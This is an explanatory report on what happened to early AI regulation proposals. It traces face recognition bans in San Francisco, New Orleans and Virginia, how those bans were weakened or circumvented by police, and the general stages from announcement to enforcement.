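# From announcement to enforcement: what happened to early AI regulation proposals, 2018–2024

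## How an AI rule gets from announcement to enforcement

AI regulation means binding rules on how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Before about 2018, few laws mentioned AI by name, and regulators and courts applied general laws on discrimination, privacy and product safety to it. Between 2018 and 2024, cities, US states, national governments and the European Union announced the first rules aimed at AI itself. These included bans on police use of face recognition (software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify or verify a person), compulsory tests for hiring software and, in the EU, a single law for the whole field. After a rule is announced, its text can change before a legislature adopts it, its compliance date can move, and officials may or may not check whether anyone complies.

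### Why rules began to appear around 2018

Much of the early evidence came from commercial products. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% for Microsoft to 34.7% for IBM, while no product exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The tests date from spring 2017, and by August 2018 all three companies had released versions with smaller gaps. The tests also covered only gender classification, which is a different task from identifying someone. The other famous example was hiring software. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the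 project, that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

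Police forces were also testing face recognition on the public. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019, using cameras to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, observed six of them and analysed 42 matches, of which identity checks confirmed eight as correct. They also found no explicit legal basis for the trials. In Florida, Orlando's police began testing Amazon's Rekognition software in December 2017 and gave up in July 2019 without getting it to work consistently with the city's cameras, according to Security Today's *Orlando Police Department Ends Facial Recognition Pilot Program With Amazon* (2019). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also tested Rekognition and announced the result in *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies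 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018). Legislators cited such findings. When US Senator Ron Wyden's office announced a bill on biased algorithms in April 2019, its press release, *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), cited Amazon's recruiting tool. Wyden told the Senate that "a flood of news reports and investigations" had brought the problem to light, according to the Congressional Record (2019). The European Commission cited the *Gender Shades* results in its February 2020 white paper on regulating AI.

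### Five stages

The history of any such rule divides into five stages.

| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A legislator or government has published a bill, a draft or a consultation text | Press releases, parliamentary records |
| Enacted | The competent body has adopted the rule as binding law | Statute books, official journals |
| Applicable | The application date has come, and organisations must now meet the duties | The rule itself, and any later law that changes its dates |
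| Checked | An authority or court has examined whether a particular organisation complies | Inspection reports, audits and court files, where someone publishes them |
| Penalised | An authority or court has imposed a fine, damages or an order to stop | Decisions and judgments |

Enforcement covers everything from the first check to the last penalty. The table lists checks and penalties separately because an authority may have issued no fines either because it checked fifty employers and all complied, or because it checked none. In the second case, the absence of fines is not evidence of compliance or non-compliance.

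Most proposals do not become law. MultiState, a US firm that tracks state legislation, counted 634 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 became law (*2025 State of State AI Policy*). An announcement can also come years after a technology is first used. London's police began trials of face recognition in 2016, but the British government did not promise a specific law on police use of it until 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). By then the technology was in regular use, and fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, had led to 173 arrests in six months. The government said police had been operating within the law because legal requirements already existed, though the Home Office called those requirements "a vast patchwork system".

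An invented case shows the difference between a rule being "applicable" and being "checked". Suppose a city council passes a law on software that ranks prospective tenants. Any landlord who uses such software must commission a yearly bias audit, in which an independent party tests whether it scores some groups less favourably than others, and must post the result online. The fine is $500 per breach. The law applies from 1 January, and the council gives enforcement to a housing department with two inspectors, who act when somebody complains. Nobody complains, because applicants don't know the software was used. A woman who is turned down for a flat has no idea that it ranked her forty-first, so she looks elsewhere. Five years later the department's list of violations is empty, as it would be whether every landlord had obeyed the law or none had.

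The obstacles in that example are real. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the ACLU, acknowledged to Dastin in 2018 that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, because candidates might never know that the employer had used a tool. Regulators can also lack the information they need. British police run about 25,000 searches a month on a national database of some 19 million custody photographs, using a face recognition algorithm that the Home Office procured. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory, published in December 2025, reported that the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the database, a very different result from the London street trials. But in a limited set of circumstances it was more likely to return wrong people from some demographic groups. The Information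 Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner, "despite regular engagement" with the Home Office and the police.

### Three forms of weakening

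A rule can lose force at several points on this path, through narrower text, a later application date, or less checking than the text provides for. Any of these changes counts as weakening here, whatever the reason for it. Legislators sometimes narrow a rule because the draft was unworkable, and a postponement may spare companies from duties that nobody has yet explained to them.

Bills tend to be narrowed in their definitions, where a few words can decide which software a law covers. MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in* reports that Jeff Thamkittikasem, who chaired a New York City task force on automated decision systems, conceded in April 2019 that the city itself needed guidance on what such a system was. For example, a draft might cover any tool that ranks job applicants, while the final version covers only tools whose rankings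 an employer follows without further thought. Amazon's recruiters looked at their tool's recommendations but, according to Dastin's sources, never relied solely on them, so the draft would have covered Amazon and the final version would not. Amendments like this are public, but few people compare the two versions. Most readers get only as far as the bill's title and stated purpose, which usually stay the same.

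Postponement is harder to notice because the duties stay the same. A later law, perhaps on another subject, changes the date they take effect, and the reason given is usually practical, such as late guidance or unfinished technical standards. A summary of the rule still describes the duties correctly, but no one has to follow them yet. The rule can be postponed again for the same reasons.

A lack of checks leaves the least evidence. A legislature has to vote to amend or postpone a law, which creates a record, but an agency can leave an inspector's post empty or wait for complaints that never come without creating one. Outsiders find out only when an auditor, a journalist or a researcher investigates, and investigators need cooperation to learn much. The London trials are documented in detail because the police let academics sit in the control rooms, attend the briefings and read internal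 documents. Without that access, the public would have known that the trials took place but little about the 14 people whom officers stopped because of incorrect matches.

### Whom a rule binds, and who can enforce it

Some AI rules govern use and bind deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as a police force or an employer. Others govern development and bind the company that makes the system. San Francisco's 2019 ban on face recognition governs only use, and it binds the city's own departments but not private companies, as MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out at the time. A development rule would have bound the vendors, for instance by requiring them to test their products on different groups before sale. Many laws, including the EU AI Act, contain both kinds of duty. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorts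 new US state laws by whether they place duties on developers or deployers.

The case for development rules is that users often cannot see what they have bought. None of the three companies in *Gender Shades* had published accuracy figures on existing tests or described its training data, so customers could not learn of the gap from the documentation. A correction by the maker also reaches every customer at once. But much of what Fussey and Murray criticised in London was how police used the system. Officers tended to presume they should intervene when it raised an alert. Watchlists contained outdated entries, so police sometimes stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Better software would not have corrected either fault, so only a rule on use could address them.

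The two kinds of rule also require different work from an enforcer. A rule on the use of AI in hiring may bind thousands of employers, most of them small, each using a tool in its own way. A rule on the makers of large AI models binds a handful of companies, but the evidence of a breach is in test results and internal decisions that outsiders cannot see. Before it had drafted any law, the European Commission warned in its white paper that the opacity of AI systems might leave enforcement authorities unable to verify how a decision was made, and that people who had been harmed might lack the evidence to build a court case.

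An authority, such as a data protection regulator or a consumer agency, can in principle inspect an organisation before anyone is harmed, and can demand documents. The Home Office's planned watchdog for police face recognition would be one such authority, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Whether an authority acts depends on its budget, technical staff and willingness to confront the organisations it deals with every week.

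Where a law contains a private right of action, a person or group can sue over a breach without waiting for an official to act, and general law sometimes allows a claim even when no AI rule exists. In 2009 San Francisco police held a driver, Denise Green, at gunpoint because a licence plate reader had wrongly reported her car as stolen; she sued, and the city paid her $495,000, according to MIT Technology Review. In Britain, Ed Bridges went to court in May 2019 over police face recognition, believing that cameras had scanned him at a peaceful protest and while he was Christmas shopping, according to the AI Now Institute (2023). The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. Green and Bridges both had reason to think that a machine had singled them out or scanned them. A job applicant whom software ranks too low usually has no such reason, so a right to sue may do little about that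 kind of harm unless the law also makes the employer disclose the tool.

### How the cases were chosen

The cases below are the early AI rules with the fullest public record: face recognition bans in US cities, an American bill and a Canadian bill that never passed, New York City's law on hiring tools, the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and China's algorithm registry. The current rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, come after these cases.

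These cases are not a random sample, and the selection probably distorts the picture in more than one direction. Rules that companies lobbied against and journalists pursued are better documented than rules that a small agency applied without dispute, so weakening is probably more common among these cases than among early AI rules in general. Failure to become law is less common among them. Most of these rules were enacted, whereas about seven in eight of the state AI bills that MultiState counted in 2025 were not. The share of these cases that reached a penalty is therefore not an estimate of the share for AI rules as a whole. The cases are better evidence of how a rule gets stuck, and at which stage.

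Some of these rules are also still changing. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome" and told the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The Senate had earlier rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, but attempts at preemption, in which federal law displaces state or local law, have continued in other forms. These attempts could still overturn a state rule that applies in December 2026.

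## San Francisco's 2019 ban on face recognition by city departments

San Francisco was the first major American city to forbid its own police to use face recognition. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, backed the ban 8 to 1 in a first vote on 14 May 2019, according to Security Magazine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The ban is one subsection of a longer surveillance law, chapter 19B of the city's Administrative Code. Voters and supervisors have loosened that law several times since, but it still contains the ban.

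### What the chapter forbids

When it took effect on 15 July 2019, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) made it "unlawful for any Department to obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or "any information obtained from" it. The definition covers any "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by the face, including searches of old mugshots as well as live cameras. The ban on information also covers results from someone else's software.

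The ban applies to every city department, board, commission and official. The district attorney and the sheriff are exempt in their investigations and prosecutions if they certify in writing that they need a particular tool. Federally regulated parts of the airport and port are also exempt.

A department that accidentally receives a face recognition result does not break the law if it did not "request or solicit" the result and logs the event in its annual surveillance report. Departments can use surveillance tools without approval for up to seven days in an emergency involving "imminent danger of death or serious physical injury". It is unclear whether this exception covers face recognition, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

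Every other surveillance tool, such as a licence plate reader or a gunshot detector, needs the supervisors' approval. Under the 2019 procedure, the department reported on the tool's purpose, cost and likely effect on civil liberties. The city's Committee on Information Technology (COIT) then drafted a policy for using it and held a public hearing, and the supervisors voted. They were to approve a policy only if the benefits outweighed the costs and the tool would not have a "disparate impact" on any community. Departments had 60 days to list the tools they already owned and 180 days to submit policies for them, and could keep using them in the meantime.

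The chapter relies on audits and lawsuits for enforcement. The city's Controller was to audit departments every year, and anyone may sue the city after giving written notice and allowing 30 days to correct the violation. A successful plaintiff gets a court order and legal fees, but no damages. The supervisors removed a clause that would have made knowing misuse of city surveillance tools a misdemeanour, so the chapter sets no fine or criminal penalty.

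### The December 2019 amendment

Read literally, the ban outlawed any city phone with built-in face recognition, even if no one used the function. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors fixed this with *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019). A department may now keep a device with a "stock, manufacturer-installed capability" if it did not acquire the device for that function, cannot delete the function and does not use it. To buy such a device, the department must also state in writing that no version without the function is available. The change counts as weakening because it narrowed the ban, but it gave up little that the ban's supporters had wanted.

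Two other changes in the same amendment had more effect on enforcement. People can no longer sue over a violation that the department corrects within 30 days of a notice. This rule suits missing reports better than face searches, which can't be undone. The amendment also added the words "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" to both halves of the ban. On a narrow reading, the ban no longer covers results from another force's software. But the exception for accidental receipt still applies only if the department did not ask for the information, a condition that would be pointless if asking were lawful. The police took the stricter view in a January 2021 bulletin, which told all officers that the ban covered information "from city or non-city entities".

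### Searches by other police forces

San Francisco's police were not using face recognition when the ban passed, MIT Technology Review noted, so an officer who wanted a search had to ask another force. In February 2023 the San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the supervisors, in an addendum to its first annual surveillance report, that two officers had done so. In May 2020 one of them twice sent photographs to a fusion centre, an office where state and local forces pool intelligence, while investigating two robberies and an assault on an elderly man. In June 2021 the other sent images of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the requests produced a match. After the police circulated alerts, a San Francisco officer recognised the stabbing suspect, and prosecutors brought charges.

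The first officer may not have known about the ordinance when making the requests, but the second probably did. The department held its first training on the ordinance on 17 September 2020, fourteen months after it took effect and almost four months after the first officer's last request. The second officer's requests came nearly five months after the bulletin went to the whole force.

The addendum drew little notice until May 2024, when MacMillan (2024) reported on it in the Washington Post. The police had counted four requests, while the Post counted at least five searches, presumably because one request covered two crimes. Evan Sernoffsky, a police spokesman, told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. The department faced no consequences from the city, and Sernoffsky would not say whether it had disciplined the officers.

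The same investigation found more searches, and more successful ones, in Austin, Texas. Austin's council passed a ban in June 2020 that also covered "information obtained" from the technology, with exceptions for imminent danger that the city manager must approve. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away with a contract for Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images collected from websites. Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of the searches, and it is unclear from the record whether they had asked for the other seven. Some of the searches appear to have produced hits. "That's him!" one officer replied to a set of photographs, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old as a suspect in an armed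 robbery. He says he is innocent, while prosecutors cite a matching hand tattoo and clothing. Austin's police denied authorising any of this and began an internal review.

Police do not always breach a city's ban by asking another agency for face recognition results. In The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), the police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said her officers could use results from other agencies and even from businesses, despite the city's ban. An aide to the councillor who wrote Boston's ban confirmed that police there might have access through other agencies. When Pittsburgh's council passed its ban in 2020, one member, Ricky Burgess, said that the city already used face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and that the bill was "simply for window dressing". San Francisco and Austin wrote their bans to prevent police from using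 face recognition through other agencies, but officers in both cities still turned to other agencies for it.

The count for San Francisco may also be too low. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of the city, told MacMillan he had seen evidence that officers would send "be on the lookout" fliers with a suspect's picture to other forces, which might run a search unasked and send back a name. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Boudin gave no number of cases, but Mike Sena, the director of the regional fusion centre, confirmed part of this account, saying his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a hit. The chapter requires departments to log results that arrive this way. The police addendum covers only requests, so it doesn't show whether Boudin is right.

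### The Secure Justice lawsuit

Secure Justice, a nonprofit that campaigns against the misuse of surveillance, sued the city in July 2024. Its director, Brian Hofer, had helped draft the ordinance. He alleged at least 60 violations, most of them about paperwork, including 42 use policies that the police had not submitted in four years, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The suit also targets social media monitoring by the city's Human Services Agency and a "people counter" in its parks, as KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) reported. Secure Justice wants a court order against the use of face recognition and an audit of the past five years.

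In the group's announcement, published by Davis Vanguard as *Secure Justice Sues SFPD for Violating Facial Recognition Ban*, Hofer argued that the breaches called into question every case the police had sent to prosecutors since the summer of 2019. The documented searches don't support so broad a claim, since none of them identified anyone. The concern would be serious if Boudin were right about the fliers, because defendants would have faced charges without knowing how the police had found them.

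Hofer complained that the police had "ignored every single right-to-cure letter", but the San Francisco Police Department did publish a reply to his group's June 2023 notice about the missing policies. The reply, *San Francisco Administrative Code 19B.8 (a)- Allegation of 19B Violation* (2023), mostly defends the delay. Under the 180-day deadline, COIT's three full-time staff would have received more than 180 impact reports and as many policies from 32 departments. One policy, on police use of private cameras, took over 12 hearings between March and October 2022. The department promised three new policy writers and one new submission a month. More than forty of its tools needed approval, so the work would have taken about three years at that pace.

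The case has also moved slowly. Hofer confirmed in 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (July 2026) that the group was still litigating two years after it sued.

### Proposition E and the bills since

In March 2024, while the dispute over missing policies continued, San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which changed the approval process. Previously, the police could not use a new tool until the Board of Supervisors had approved a policy for it. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, they may start at once if they submit a policy "within one year of the use or acquisition", and may continue after that year "unless the Board adopts an ordinance that disapproves the Policy". The Board has no deadline to vote, and the police can keep using the tool if it never does.

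Proposition E also exempted police drones and public safety cameras from the chapter. According to some press accounts, including SFist's *Report SFPD skirting SF's facial recognition ban by just farming requests out* (2024), it allowed the police to fly drones with face recognition, but the code does not state this. The one-year rule cannot cover face recognition, because the ban overrides the rest of the chapter. Whether the ban still applies to drones and public safety cameras is less clear. The exemption removes them from the whole chapter, including the ban, but the ban applies "notwithstanding" everything else in the chapter, so a court could rule either way. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Use of Non City Entity Surveillance Cameras* (2023) explicitly forbids face recognition with privately owned cameras.

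Police GPS trackers have nothing to do with face recognition, but they show how the new procedure works. In October 2024 the police began a pilot of projectile trackers, which officers can use instead of a car chase. The supervisors approved a policy for the trackers almost 18 months later, in April 2026, in Ordinance 50-26, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* (2026). Before Proposition E, the police would have had to wait for that vote before starting the pilot.

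| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinance 107-19, June 2019 | Sets out the ban, the approval process and the right to sue | Passed 10–1 |
| Ordinance 286-19, December 2019 | Allows devices with built-in face recognition; bars suits over corrected violations | Passed 11–0 |
| Proposition E, March 2024 | Lets police use new tools before approval; exempts drones and public safety cameras | Passed by voters |
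| Ordinance 284-24, December 2024 | Cuts reporting; departments write their own policies | Passed 10–0 |
| Dorsey bill, September 2025 | Makes it costlier to sue the city under the chapter | Pending in July 2026 |
| Ordinance 50-26, April 2026 | Approves police location trackers | Passed 9–1 |
| Code clean-up bill, 2026 | Audits every five years instead of every year | Before the Board in July 2026 |

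Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who had written the original law, sponsored the December 2024 changes, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024). After their first report, departments now report every two years. They no longer have to summarise how often they share surveillance data with outside bodies, which might have shown police images going to other forces. In exchange, reports must give the date and place of each violation and mention any complaints about face recognition results, and COIT must publish the backlog of unapproved tools every six months.

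Supervisor Matt Dorsey, a former police spokesman, wants to go further and limit lawsuits. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* quoted him as calling the chapter "an onerous mess" that encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits". The separate proposal on audits is part of a bill of more than 350 pages that trims reporting duties across the city government. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the previous year's audit had criticised the exemptions that law enforcement agencies could claim and noted that no city body was formally responsible for monitoring surveillance technology. Lee Hepner, who helped write the chapter as Peskin's aide, warned that in five years departments could lawfully erase the data and the time limit for legal claims could run out.

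### The case for loosening the law, and the case against

Mayor London Breed promoted Proposition E as a public safety measure that would give the police more flexibility (Kennedy, 2024, *Police circumvent FRT bans by asking neighbors for help*). The police also cite the administrative burden, which is a good argument. A procedure that needs a dozen hearings for one policy cannot handle forty tools, and Peskin's amendment was partly a concession on this point. But the burden comes from the approval process for other tools. The ban requires no policies or hearings, apart from some paperwork for devices with face recognition built in. An argument for lifting the ban would have to rest on crimes that the police could otherwise solve. The San Francisco searches provide no example, though Austin's provide a few if the charges hold up.

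The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* includes a coalition statement that face surveillance is "incompatible with a healthy democracy", an objection that more accurate software would not meet. Secure Justice relies more on mistakes. MacMillan counted at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, whom police had arrested after face recognition searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concentrates on the right to sue. Without a way to enforce such laws, it argues, many police forces "will just ignore the law". Its example is a state law that requires elected officials to approve military equipment for the police. The law has no enforcement mechanism, and according to EFF, San Francisco's police knowingly ignored it.

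### Whether the ban has failed

SFist suggested in 2024 that San Francisco's rule might have been "a sham ban" all along, and 48 Hills wrote in 2026 that later changes had undercut it "into ineffectuality". The evidence for these criticisms is a handful of searches by two officers, the last in June 2021. The evidence against them is that the city has no face recognition system of its own. The San Francisco Police Department publishes an inventory of 25 surveillance tools, and none is described as face recognition. The inventory does include an "Automatic Biometric Identification System", and the police compiled the inventory themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an outside inspection would be. Still, the police would have had little reason to email Daly City if they could run their own searches.

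The few documented searches are a minimum, and the true number could be close to that or many times higher. Police rarely mention face recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. San Francisco police can check who has searched their licence plate reader database, and a police compliance audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 "improper inquiries" in the past year, according to 48 Hills. But the city has no such database for face searches that other forces run.

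The ban has probably kept the city from buying a system and using it routinely, unlike the ban in New Orleans, which the council reversed. It did not stop officers from getting searches done elsewhere. The police department investigated the first officer's requests, and the city's Department of Police Accountability investigated the second's. Neither investigation led to a penalty for the police department, and any discipline of the officers is secret. The remaining way to enforce the ban is to sue, which Dorsey's bill would make more expensive.

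## Face recognition bans that were reversed, and bans that held

San Francisco has kept its ban. New Orleans passed a similar one in December 2020 but lifted much of it nineteen months later. Its police then appear to have broken the looser rules too, with help from a private camera network. Virginia also replaced a ban with rules, but its police have reported no use of face recognition since.

### New Orleans, 2020 to 2022

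For years New Orleans officials denied that the city's police used face recognition. In November 2020 they admitted that detectives had access to it through the state police and the FBI. The local news site The Lens reported in *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use* that the city justified its earlier denials by saying it did not own the software. Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, told the council, "I had no idea we even had access to this".

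The council voted 6–1 for a ban a month after the admission. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the original draft would have required approval and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system, much as San Francisco's law did. Councilman Jason Williams had written that draft with a campaign group, Eye on Surveillance. The council cut those parts and kept outright bans on four technologies: face recognition, crime prediction software, devices that imitate phone masts to collect data from calls, and "characteristic tracking", which follows people by traits such as clothing or build. No official could "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" any of them. The city could still use face recognition evidence it received, unless that evidence was "generated by, with the knowledge of, or at the request of the City".

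When the council passed the ban, murders had fallen to their lowest level in decades. In the first half of 2022, New Orleans had 145 murders, far more per head than any other American city, Myers reported in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and several business groups argued that a depleted force needed more tools. Councilman Eugene Green proposed lifting all four bans in February 2022, withdrew that bill in June and introduced a narrower one, which the council passed 4–2 on 21 July. It let police use the phone devices and again request face recognition searches when investigating listed violent crimes. The bans on crime prediction and characteristic tracking stayed.

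Supporters of the change relied on individual investigations. Sergeant David Barnes told the council about a suspected serial rapist whose picture the police had obtained during the ban. They identified him much later, from DNA, after another abduction and rape. The Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members sell face recognition, retold the case in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). Barnes said only that a search could have found the man sooner, which would have required his photograph to be in the database. When Councilwoman Lesli Harris questioned him, he could not say how often the police had used the technology before the ban or what the results were.

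Under the new procedure, a detective first had to try every other way of identifying the person, then get a supervisor's permission and send a still image to a state fusion centre in Baton Rouge. Examiners there compared it with a database and returned a match only if at least two of them agreed. A match alone could not justify an arrest, and the police could not use face recognition as a general "surveillance tool". Amendments to require a judge's approval and regular reports on results failed because one council member, Helena Moreno, was absent with COVID-19 symptoms. The ACLU of Louisiana objected that the ordinance relied on police "promises to write their own rules and follow them" and did not ensure that the public would hear of violations.

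### Project NOLA's live alerts

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other buildings. In early 2023 it began adding cameras that recognise faces, eventually about 200. In May 2025 The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* described the system. Lagarde kept a watchlist of wanted people, drawing partly on police mugshots. When a camera found a likely match, software sent the name and location to an app on officers' phones, and officers went looking for the person.

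A 2024 case shows how far this was from the official procedure. A detective investigating a phone snatching sent Lagarde stills from a city camera. Lagarde used a clothing recognition tool to find earlier footage of the suspect, then ran face recognition on the better images and gave the detective a possible name. The detective matched the man's tattoos to photographs on social media and got a warrant. Lagarde added the man's face to his watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and sent police an alert. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the face recognition.

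Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests, but outsiders cannot verify the figure because the group published no full list. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges. By then the police had to report their searches to the council, but none of these cases appeared in the reports. The lawful route produced very little. A 2023 federal audit counted 19 requests to the fusion centre and one match, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. Investigators also complained about the delays, so officers had a strong reason to call Lagarde.

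Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, told Project NOLA on 8 April 2025 to switch off the automatic alerts until she was sure they were lawful. The Post had begun requesting records about them in February. She also promised a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts and how often the matches were wrong. But the pause covered only the app. Lagarde's staff still saw the alerts and passed locations to the police by phone, text and email. In December 2025 he was still sending officers "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*

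Green and Councilman Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance to legalise the arrangement. It would have let the police and partners such as Project NOLA use live face recognition in return for quarterly reports on watchlists, matches, arrests and accuracy. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own system, with limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, wanted the 2020 ban restored. In *Project Dystopia*, Agaro (2025) argued for EPIC that a police force unable to follow modest restrictions should not get more authority.

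After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. His mayoral campaign told Axios that the ordinance needed "further study on impacts" and also mentioned a new state law on federal immigration enforcement (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*). Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana feared that state or federal agencies could take over any system the city built, whatever limits a city ordinance set. The withdrawal left the 2022 rules in force, and Project NOLA kept operating outside them.

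*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, by the ACLU analyst Jay Stanley (April 2026), reports findings from thousands of pages that Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer and activist, obtained through records requests. Emails indicated that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects with face recognition. Wollenweber also said he had confirmed through records that the department never ordered officers to stop.

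Stanley also quoted an email of 5 November 2025 in which Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account and expected to "switch PN back on to the NOPD" soon. Project NOLA had cut off officers' remote viewing of its cameras in September, after homicide footage reached a television production company, and restored it after meeting Kirkpatrick on 4 November. Live alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*, so the reactivated account was probably for ordinary viewing. The email is weaker evidence than the photographs, which ordinary viewing doesn't explain. The records end in November 2025, and Stanley acknowledged that he had no proof of use after that.

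### When is a request a "use"?

Wollenweber had filed a complaint against officers who sent photographs to Project NOLA. The department dismissed it, saying such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. The argument is that Project NOLA owns the software, chooses the watchlist and runs the searches, while officers merely receive information. Jason Williams, who had drafted the 2020 ban as a councilman and was district attorney by 2025, made a similar case to the Post. He said that if Lagarde reported a crime on a particular block, it was "no different than Miss Johnson looking out of her window".

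The comparison works fairly well for a tip that nobody asked for. It works badly for the phone theft, where the detective approached Lagarde and supplied the pictures, and the Post found that police had done this in many cases. Under the 2022 procedure, New Orleans officers also never run the software themselves, because examiners at the fusion centre do it for them. If asking someone else to search is not "use", the requirements for a supervisor's approval and reports to the council would never apply. The clothing search is a further problem because the council had kept its ban on software that tracks people by what they wear.

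The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), a draft revision of its manual, would have required officers to log every request, including those made through "any outside entity". The department could argue that it would not have needed a new rule if the old one already covered outside entities.

The department in effect ruled on its own conduct, and the complaint ended with no finding of a breach and no penalty. Defendants had little chance to challenge the practice because most arrest reports did not mention face recognition. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, told the Post that a private operator also doesn't have to share information about its matches.

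### Virginia's ban and the rules that replaced it

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies, etc* (2021) took effect on 1 July 2021. It barred local and campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute "expressly authorized" it, and none did. EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) noted that the state police could continue using it.

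The Virginia General Assembly voted to replace the ban eight months later, in March 2022. The replacement, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), became law on 27 April.

| | 2021 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Local and campus police | No purchase or deployment without a specific statute | May use it for 14 listed purposes |
| State police | Not covered | Covered |
| Control of the system | Any authorising statute must give the force "exclusive control" | May use outside services if the state has approved the software |
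| Accuracy | No standard | At least 98% true positives in a federal test, with minimal variation between demographic groups |
| Matches as evidence | No rule | Cannot support a warrant, but can help to clear a suspect |
| Live tracking in public | No separate rule | Forbidden |
| Public reporting | None | Every year |
| Penalty for misuse | None | A misdemeanour; dismissal for a second violation |

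The listed purposes are broad and include identifying witnesses, missing persons, people in lawful detention and anyone police reasonably suspect of a crime. Police don't need a warrant to run a search. A law review article, *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, also criticised the lack of protection for people exercising their right to protest, which Colorado and Washington had included. The change counts as weakening, though the new text is stricter in some respects, since it binds the state police and makes misuse a crime.

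As in New Orleans, supporters cited unsolved crimes, among them a murder at a cash machine in Falls Church for which police had pictures of the suspects but little else. Lobbying also played a part. State Senator Scott Surovell, a sponsor of the new law, told Reuters that the 2021 process had limited the companies' input and that this time their lobbyists came prepared (Dave 2022, *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*). Lashrecse Aird, who had led the campaign for the ban as a state delegate, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans elsewhere. Dropping the "exclusive control" requirement probably helped them a lot, since EPIC read it as excluding Clearview AI and other commercial products.

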